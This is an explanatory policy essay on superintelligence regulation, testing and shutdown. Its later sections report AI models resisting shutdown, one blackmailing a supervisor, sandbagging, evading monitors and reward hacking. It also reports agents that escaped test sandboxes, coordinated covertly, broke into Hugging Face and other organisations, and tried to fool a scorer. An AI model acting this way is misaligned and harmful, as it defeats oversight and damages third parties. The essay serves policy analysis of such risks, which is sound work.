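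Voluntary testing can survive if the firms meet repeatedly. Suppose each firm values a payoff in the next round at w times the same payoff now, and both stop testing for good once either cheats. Always testing is then worth 3/(1 − w), while cheating now is worth 4 + 2w/(1 − w), so testing is at least as good when w is one half or more. But each firm must be able to see whether the other has cheated, and must care enough about later rounds. Cheating is harder to detect when companies keep their tests secret, and companies care less about later rounds when they think the next model may decide the race.

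Voluntary testing is also stable when it places little burden on firms. If customers, insurers or courts punish careless firms enough to lower the payoff for cutting corners alone from 4 to below 3, testing becomes the best reply to a rival that tests. The agreements with CAISI probably work partly because a few weeks of access rarely delay a product by much and can reveal faults the company would want to fix anyway. A pause is a far greater burden, so this game would predict Anthropic's decision to stop promising one unless it had a significant lead.

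An expected fine above 1 changes the result by making testing the better choice for each firm, whatever its rival does. Cutting corners then yields less than 3 if the rival tests and less than 1 if the rival also cuts corners. The expected fine is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so if regulators catch one offender in four, the fine must exceed 4.

A mandate changes what a company does only if the company would otherwise have cut corners and the mandate covers the step that costs money. Warner's bill would require developers that now refuse access to grant it, and would stop the others from withdrawing it when competition got tougher, but it would not require anyone to act on a bad result.

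### If only one country acts

American fines don't apply to a foreign rival. If the American firm must test and the foreign firm skips testing, the American firm gets 1 and the foreign firm gets 4, whereas both would have got 2 without the law. This is the displacement argument, that strict rules at home move dangerous work to places with weaker rules and give those places the lead.

*Racing to the Precipice* suggests a reply to the displacement objection, although its model does not include a regulator. In its race between two teams at enmity 1, neither team knows its own or the other's skill. If a rule forces one team to be fully safe, its rival can win with less risk, and the rival's best choice of safety rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. The rival wins two thirds of the time, so the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to about 2/3 × 0.18, or 12 per cent. The regulated team wins the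 remaining third of the time, always safely, up from a 25 per cent chance of winning safely without the rule. Displacement is therefore a strong objection to a safety rule only if the foreign rival would be just as careless without a close competitor.

A ban is harder to defend this way because it takes the country's own team out of the race entirely. In the model, the remaining team then has no competitor and can be fully safe. At enmity 1, the country that stopped still gets a payoff of zero, because it considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 0.2, so that corner-cutting counts for much more than skill, stopping is better than racing. Racing is then worth only 0.15 to each side, while leaving the race to a careful rival is worth 0.5.

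All of this assumes that a careful team can build the system safely. MIRI thinks nobody can with current methods. If MIRI is right, a ban in one country only delays the disaster, perhaps by slowing foreign laboratories that learn from American ones. People who agree with MIRI therefore have the strongest reason to want an international ban.

The fullest public argument on the subject is Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira. Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, defended its call for a prohibition. Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed it. (He joined OpenAI in July 2026, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), so he now works for a company that a ban would restrict.)

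Ball said that choosing to slow down while other countries carried on would mean giving up a great deal. Tegmark replied that there are two races with China. One is for economic and military strength, and countries win it by building powerful tools they can control. The other is to release a superintelligence that nobody can control, which he called a "suicide race". He expects the Chinese Communist Party to forbid anything that might overthrow it, and repeated Elon Musk's account of Chinese officials looking dismayed in 2023 when Musk warned them of that danger.

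The distinction is useful, but a second-hand story about one meeting is weak evidence of Chinese policy. A party that values control might ban superintelligence, or it might build one in a state laboratory if it believed it could keep control. Tegmark's argument holds only if Beijing also shares his view of the danger.

### Treaties that depend on what others do

With the same payoffs, whether a country expects to gain by building superintelligence alone depends on how dangerous it thinks building is. Two countries each choose between building and holding back, where building replaces cutting corners. If both hold back, each gets 3. Whoever builds has a chance q of losing control, in which case everybody gets 0. A country that builds alone gets 4 if it keeps control, so its expected payoff is 4 × (1 − q), which is less than 3 when q is above 25 per cent.

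Above that level, neither country gains by breaking a ban that the other is keeping. But if one country is building, the other does better by building too, since 2 × (1 − q) is more than 1 × (1 − q). Mutual restraint and racing are therefore both stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A conditional treaty, under which each country stops only if the other does, could move them from racing to restraint. Below 25 per cent, a treaty would also need penalties, because each country would gain by cheating.

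Tegmark and Ball are both far from that boundary. When asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, Tegmark said it was "definitely over 90%" that people would lose control if companies could keep releasing systems without approval. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent. Building alone is worth less than 0.4 on Tegmark's figure and almost 4 on Ball's. Their definitions of catastrophe differ, but by far too little to explain the gap. Arguments about China or treaty design are unlikely to bring two people with those estimates to the same policy.

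Neither figure has much behind it. Tegmark cited a paper he wrote with students, which calculated that one popular method of controlling superintelligence would fail 92 per cent of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. A calculation about one method is not a forecast for the world, where people may find another or decide not to build the system. Ball relied partly on his belief that the leading companies would not release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, had not known what it would do either. (He wrongly said that it harmed over 100,000 American babies. The worldwide number was probably nearer 10,000, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve the drug, which helps his case for approval before sale.)

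Much of the disagreement is about how much power intelligence gives. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), Tegmark argued that humans cage tigers, which are stronger, because humans are smarter. A commenter on *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a LessWrong post about Ball's views, suggests that the dispute is about whether the things that could cause an extinction are too difficult even for a very intelligent system. Ball can therefore expect superintelligence within 20 years, as he told Robert Wiblin in an interview, without expecting a takeover.

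People also disagree about how much they would lose by waiting. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because it would pursue its own objectives without human control. The magazine's reply, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, says that a system able to design a deadly virus might also design a universal vaccine. This argument is convincing only if a specialised tool, which a narrowly written ban would allow, could not design the vaccine.

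A conditional treaty needs terms for dealing with countries that stay out. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti wants the United States to adopt a ban at home, make bilateral agreements and work with its allies to deter development elsewhere. Another bill from Sanders, written with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would pause the construction of AI data centres and stop exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable safety laws (*Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data…*, Effective Altruism Forum). The export restrictions would give other governments a reason to pass such laws, but also to make their own chips.

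Earlier treaties have used both methods. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts its members' trade with non-members in the chemicals it controls. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Some of them never have, so it is still not in force. An AI treaty with a similar condition would keep its members from having to stop alone, but one important country could delay it indefinitely.

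### Checking that others have stopped

Countries will keep a conditional promise only if they can tell whether others are keeping theirs. Inspectors cannot detect superintelligence from a distance, so they would have to watch the chips and data centres that developers need to build it. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so inspectors could start with them.

Very large training runs are hard to hide. At about 10^15 operations a second, the speed used earlier for an H100 chip, a 30-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 39,000 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site needs about 54 megawatts, which a grid operator would notice. But a 30-day run of 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, needs only about 390 chips and half a megawatt, and would fit in an ordinary warehouse. Satellites might find the larger site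 but not the smaller one. To enforce the lower limit, inspectors would need a register of every chip's location from the factory on, and they would still have to find the chips sold before the register existed.

Inspectors cannot tell from a count of declared chips whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited model. They could check records of the computation or measure how much data the chips exchange, since training has usually needed faster connections between them. However, much recent training consists of letting a model attempt problems and rewarding its successes, and most of that computation looks like ordinary use.

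Inspections would also have to be frequent. About 4,000 chips diverted from a declared site could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in a month. Inspectors who came every three months might not discover the missing chips until somebody had copied the finished model elsewhere. Continuous monitoring would solve that problem, but governments would resist it at military sites, and companies would worry about their secrets.

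Verification of a ban can be imperfect, but inspectors must find serious cheating early enough for other countries to respond. This will get harder as better training methods shrink the training runs inspectors have to find. Chip and data-centre inspections, like compute thresholds, therefore suit a pause better than a permanent ban.

### Who would control the controllers?

Ball fears tyranny most, more than losing the race to China. He argues that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only an approved group could do this, which would give it a monopoly, perhaps as part of a global cartel of governments. He imagines a society in which a few people control the most powerful tools, a protected class lives off its legal privileges, and everyone else has little say.

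In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, a March 2026 interview, Ball describes how the US Department of War designated Anthropic's Claude a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government would have had more leverage if it could also have refused Anthropic a licence. The department in Sanders and Casar's bill would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's Senate office. Somebody would have to make sure that officials destroyed such a system rather than kept it.

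Tegmark answers that leaving superintelligence to companies would concentrate power even more, in "a tiny clique in San Francisco". He has a point, but it shows only that both courses are dangerous. A government might at least be strong enough to break up a private monopoly, unless the company's AI systems had made the company stronger than the government. A state with a monopoly would control the police and the army as well as the AI systems.

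Tegmark also proposed a milder method than a ban enforced by a single approved laboratory. Congress could set up an agency like the FDA without having to define superintelligence. Companies would have to convince independent experts that a powerful system's harms were acceptably small before releasing it. He compared this to nuclear power, where a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building.

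Ball replied that aviation regulators approve particular parts and procedures without asking anyone to prove that a plane will never crash. Nobody has an equivalent list for a general-purpose model. He also thinks an agency with such broad powers would attract every group that AI threatens. He predicted that nine judges would all vote no if asked whether a future model would take over the world, but that a panel of interest groups might block the same model to protect jobs.

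Tegmark agreed that this could happen and said he would be happy to start with one requirement, a good quantitative case that a system would not overthrow the US government. Ball was open in principle to guarantees about how companies test their models, and accepted that lawsuits cannot deal with a disaster whose damage exceeds the company's assets. Both positions are compatible with a law that names a few catastrophic harms, requires evidence about them and forbids the agency to consider anything else. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would have to cover internal use as well as release.

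Ball may since have come to take the danger seriously enough to consider something close to the cartel he warned about in 2025. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of a lecture he gave in October 2026, reports that he discussed restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. He reportedly preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation, which he feared would drive development underground, as the war on drugs had done to the drug trade.

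## Experiments on shutdown and on the reliability of tests

When Lieu and Moran introduced their shutdown bill in July 2026, Semafor warned that a model might resist shutdown by copying itself, hiding its motives or disabling the switch. Semafor also reported that models had "already been caught trying all three". Much of the evidence for such claims comes from laboratory experiments, which can show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is in ordinary use.

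### Do models accept shutdown?

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems to request one at a time. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request would start a script to shut it down. If the model went on to answer later problems, the researchers counted it as resisting shutdown. They ran more than 100,000 trials.

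According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when they were not told to allow it. When the user's message told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if its task was unfinished lowered its rate to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the message said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

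Whether models obeyed depended on the instruction's placement as well as its wording. They obeyed less often when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. *Existential Indifference* (2026) cites a peak interference rate of 97 per cent, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

These results don't show that the models wanted to survive, because they also had a task to finish and the shutdown looked like an obstacle to it. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with three leading models and told them exactly how to comply: keep requesting problems until the script ran. The models then stopped resisting. They also didn't resist when told that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them and install a better system. A model with a drive for self-preservation would have had the most reason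 to resist in that case, although such a blunt message may also have made it easier for the models to recognise that they were being tested.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives further reasons for caution: nothing harmful would have happened if the models had carried on, the study used only one kind of task, and most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. He is right that this is poor evidence about catastrophes. But a shutdown law has to work even when an operator gives a hurried or ambiguous order, and a model that carries on because it puts its task first may be as hard to stop as one that is trying to survive.

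A few words in the instructions changed Grok 4's resistance rate from 72 per cent to 2 per cent, so a company that had to report a single rate could get almost any number it liked by choosing the wording. A regulator should fix a range of wordings and tasks in advance. The experiment also supports the case for an off switch outside the model's reach, because Palisade's shutdown script ran on the same virtual computer the models were using. The study did not test whether a model could keep running after its operator cut off the servers.

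### Other shutdown experiments

In a test by Anthropic researchers (Lynch et al., 2025), Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This experiment comes closer than Palisade's to the manipulation that theorists worry about, but the researchers had put both the shutdown plan and the means of blackmail in the emails.

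*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that a robot Palisade tested in December 2025 showed some resistance to shutdown, even though its instructions allowed it to be shut down. The paper also argues that the differences between companies' models in Palisade's earlier study point to choices made in training rather than something common to all language models. That would be good news for lawmakers, since a company can change how it trains a model.

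Several researchers ask models what they would choose. Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human ratings of their answers. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a small model picks KEEP or STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper notes that choosing KEEP does not demonstrate a motive of self-preservation. The choice also does not show what the model would do with access to real controls.

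*Existential Indifference* describes a 2026 benchmark, TBSP, that deals better with the problem of motive. A model has to decide whether new software should replace old software. In one version, the model is the old software, and in the other it is the replacement. If it invents switching costs when it would be replaced but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement, an honest view of the upgrade cannot explain the difference. Such a difference is useful evidence against letting a model advise on its own retirement, but weaker evidence that the model would act to prevent it.

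### Models that recognise a test

Anyone who measures shutdown behaviour has to consider evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, studied it with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained o3 to apply written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

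However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The models took fewer covert actions when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more when they weakened it. The improvement may therefore have come partly from better recognition of tests. In one experimental training run, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent.

To see how much this could distort a result, suppose a model misbehaves at rate r when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does, and that it recognises a share a of its tests. Testers will then measure a rate of (1 − a) × r. If r is 10 per cent and a is 20.6 per cent, the level Apollo and OpenAI reported, they will measure 7.9 per cent, which understates the problem by about a fifth but is still alarming. If a is 95 per cent, they will measure 0.5 per cent. The true share may be higher than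 20.6 per cent, because Apollo and OpenAI counted only awareness that appeared in written reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

Lynch and colleagues' blackmail experiment suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can have a large effect on its behaviour. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated the situation was real, and 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated it was a test. The comparison doesn't prove that awareness caused the difference, because the runs may have differed in other ways.

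OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for "verbalized metagaming", or written reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to stress that the measure covers only what appears in that reasoning. In the revision, the company also warned that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

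The same document reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. Astra could underperform in tests without being detected when OpenAI told it to, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. These tests mostly measured what Astra can do when instructed, so they don't show that it does this unprompted, but they do make written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If a later model's written reasoning shows less awareness of being tested, testers won't know whether the model recognises fewer tests or just mentions them less.

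In a 2025 exercise, UK AISI compared ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform, and its investigators could not reliably identify them. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite precautions.

Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. In 2025 UK AISI built coding tests and asked four models, including GPT-5 and an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, to tell them apart from records of real work. The models did little better than guessing. Newer models may do better, and an ordinary coding session is easier to imitate than an attempt to overthrow a government.

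### GPT-6 Astra before its release

The most important pre-release result of 2026 came from UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The institute switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, then gave the model hacking tasks in a simulation with no connection to live systems. It was looking for supply-chain attacks on targets outside the assigned task. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people's programs rely on.

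Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After UK AISI changed its instructions to limit the task to a named set of local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval.

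The percentages match attacks in 14 and 3 of 48 runs. If UK AISI ran each model 48 times, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 18 to 43 per cent for Astra and 2 to 17 per cent for Sol, and the gap between them would be unlikely to be chance. We could conclude less from GPT-5.5's lack of attacks, because a model that attacked in 5 per cent of runs would have about a one in twelve chance of finishing 48 without one.

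OpenAI's own tests gave very different results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI found Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. According to the system card, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both sets of results may be right, because a model can behave better than its predecessor on most work and worse on difficult hacking tasks. That is a good reason to have independent testers who design their own tests.

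None of these figures estimates how often Astra would attack real software. Suppose customers give a model 100 million tasks a day, one in 10,000 of them resembles UK AISI's test, and the normal filters stop 99 per cent of attacks. If the model attacked in 29.2 per cent of the similar tasks, about 29 attacks a day would get through. If only one task in 10 million resembled the test, about one attack would get through every 34 days. Nobody has reliable numbers for these assumptions, so comparing models under the same conditions is more useful to a regulator than the rate itself. That comparison suggests that this risk grew from one OpenAI model to the next.

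UK AISI considers simulation awareness the main limit on its results, because Astra may have acted differently if it noticed signs that nothing was real. A model might restrain itself because it is being watched, which would lower the rate, or attack because it sees no victims, which would raise it. The institute concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents that the behaviour was possible outside a simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents had already acted against real people in 10 of 122 test runs in July.

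Testers knew to look for these attacks partly because something similar had already happened. UK AISI calls information from earlier incidents valuable, but says that how to find new kinds of failure remains an open technical question. Mandatory access to the model would not solve that by itself, because testers would still need to think of the right test.

### Cheating, and tests of ability

Models also break the rules of tests in less dramatic ways. In UK AISI's hacking exercises, a model has to find hidden strings of text by a permitted route. The Decoder reports that all five models in one study sometimes tried forbidden shortcuts. The reported rate ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. When the testers asked afterwards, models often described what they had done as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect a real misunderstanding.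 A model that cheats may lack the skill the exercise was meant to measure. Its score can then be too high, so testers have to read the transcripts as well as count the successes.

Testing what a model can do is easier than testing how it will behave. In December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The 12 successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into the network, but they leave some doubt about its exact success rate, because a model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

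Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists three conditions that favoured the attacker: the models' safeguards were off, no security staff were watching, and a configuration error gave the models more access than UK AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The test could also have understated the models' abilities, since UK AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human guide might improve their performance.

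Zero Energy also became outdated almost immediately. UK AISI had planned to use it for several months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the company released the model with stricter safeguards about two weeks before the findings came out. The public learned only after the model was on sale that testing had found a dangerous ability. A law that required access for testers but not earlier publication of their findings would not change that.

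Outside testers can also find ordinary faults that a company has missed. In July 2025 CAISI's specialists discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. They first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but after more work they built an attack that succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI had received early access to the product, but it did this work on the version already released. If CAISI had stopped at its first conclusion, by choice or because of a deadline, its report would have been wrongly reassuring.

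### How much a clean test should reassure anyone

A test that finds a dangerous ability is stronger evidence than one that finds none. If a model breaks into a network, testers know that it can, but if it fails, it may still be able to, because the testers may have used poor instructions, stopped too early or tested the wrong thing.

Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. Their test catches 70 per cent of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.9), or about 3 per cent. Now suppose dangerous models are good at recognising tests, so the test catches only 10 per cent of them. A clean result then lowers the chance only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9), or about 9 per cent, so officials learn almost nothing from it.

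Lawmakers should therefore be more willing to delay a release because of a bad result than to excuse a company from other duties because of a good one. A developer whose model passes should still have to monitor it and maintain a working shutdown switch. If passing protected the developer from lawsuits, it would have a strong reason to prefer tests that find few problems.

### Stopping a system from outside

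If the developer's switch failed and a model had spread to computers around the world, governments would have few good choices. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines three options: a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics below; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialised AI tools used against the rogue system. Vermeer chose them because a government might be able to carry them out quickly and alone.

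None of the three measures is reliable, and all carry severe risks of collateral damage, according to a summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). A pulse strong enough to disable data centres could also disable hospitals and power grids. The internet is made up of tens of thousands of separately run networks with no master switch, and cutting the links between them would not stop a copy already running inside one. An AI built to hunt another might itself be hard to control. Vermeer calls his work preliminary, and no government could safely try most of these measures at full scale. His paper is an engineering judgement about possible responses and does not show that any current model could spread this way.

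A less drastic option is for cloud companies to disconnect the machines running a model. The size of today's largest models makes this possible. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so a single running copy would need at least 13 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Cloud companies own many of the machines that could run such a model and can disconnect a customer within minutes. SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to keep that ability. Disconnection would help much less against a smaller model that fits on one chip, or against copies in countries that refused to cooperate.

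Cloud companies would need to know whom to disconnect and who had the authority to order it. In an exercise for RAND, participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that working out who or what was behind the attack was a key need, and that the response depended on plans and technical abilities that already existed. Such an exercise can show where officials would get stuck, but not how well those plans would work. A shutdown law could deal with part of the problem beforehand by naming the official who gives the order, listing the cloud companies that must be able to obey it and requiring them to practise.

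## Incidents of 2026 in which a model was tested, stopped or withdrawn

Between June and September 2026, companies and officials stopped or held back several frontier models, acting anywhere from hours to weeks after a warning. These few cases show who notices problems with a model, who has the authority to act, and whether a shutdown law, a ban or pre-release testing would have made a difference.

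### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a known software flaw to turn into a working attack. The agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, two models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size, which did most of the damage. Only a few employees used the research model, and the company never meant to release it.

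The behaviour began during training in May. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not access, and it tried to reach the internet by attacking Artifactory, a store of software packages and one of the few tools it had. On 12 May another agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload a file it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and at about that time a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity. OpenAI later found that its training had rewarded similar tricks. One agent, told to recreate a hidden program, broke into the place where the program was stored, copied it and received full credit.

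On 26 June agents in a hacking test took administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test but advised that nobody needed to stop it. The activity continued until the agents overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI then took the system offline, blocked the flaws it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for security incidents had not yet realised that the agents were exchanging messages.

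A day later agents were doing so again, this time in the names of Artifactory's folders, and had found another way onto the internet. On 10 July one of them found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the others. On 11 July agents uploaded specially built datasets that made Hugging Face's servers first reveal secrets and then run the agents' commands. Less than 13 hours after first running code in one small part of the system, they had administrator access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never reached the live product.

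OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part.

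Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. The agents worked out within hours how to generate the flags. But they assumed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, and the agents could simply have submitted the flags.

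Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions. Hiding the solutions better would not have stopped agents that were trying to understand the scorer, but removing the impossible tasks would have helped under either explanation. Agents joined the attack even after writing in their reasoning that it was outside their task, so stating the limits more clearly might not have been enough.

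### Who noticed, and what a law would have changed

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert because agents were now attacking the company's own systems, and OpenAI began stopping the tests. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

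OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, so a law requiring it to have that ability would have changed nothing. It might have made a large difference if OpenAI had been required to decide in advance when to shut tests down, as California's vetoed SB 1047 proposed. If OpenAI had been required to stop any test whose agents took over a shared system, it would have stopped on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

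Officials could hardly have interrupted an attack that took only hours and that they did not know about, but they could have acted on the earlier signs if OpenAI had told them. Under a 15-day reporting deadline like the one in H.R. 9917, a report on the events of 26 May would have been due by 10 June, a month before the attack, although the bill's definitions probably would not cover any of these events.

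Pre-release testing would not have helped. The research model had no release date from which to schedule testing, and OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The public version of Sol differs from the version in the test. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the software and standing instructions that customers receive could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. Testers who examined only the public version might therefore have found little wrong.

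The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would probably have prevented the breach if it had taken effect early enough, because a model of Sol's size very likely took more than 10^25 operations to train. The pause would also have stopped every other model of that size.

### Break-ins during other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports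 that the earliest cases dated from April and that two of the three organisations had not noticed.

The break-ins were over before anyone knew about them. A shutdown duty or power cannot stop a break-in that nobody has noticed, and spot checks would probably have missed these. Reading a random 1 per cent of the runs would have given only about a 6 per cent chance of finding any of the six. Companies need to search all their records, and a law could require them to do so routinely rather than after a rival has been embarrassed.

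UK AISI had the same problem with its own tests four days after OpenAI's announcement. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison, the activity took place on 25–28 July. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent opened an account on GitHub, where programmers share code, invented false identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American reports that AISI noticed the problem from unusual network traffic and found no evidence of harm. AISI contained it about an hour after discovering it, so most of the delay came before the discovery. A second outside tester reported further cases on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples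 of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Both OpenAI and AISI had switched off Sol's hacking filters for the tests in which it acted against real targets. A mandatory testing law that led more organisations to run such tests could cause more break-ins unless it also set standards for containment.

OpenAI's main lesson was that each barrier should work independently of the others. Three independent barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts all fail together once in a million, but if all three rely on a shared component that fails once in 100 attempts, they are no safer than a single barrier. Artifactory came close to being such a component, because agents used it both to communicate and to escape.

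### Why Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and at the same time gave a small group of security organisations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Their report reached the government.

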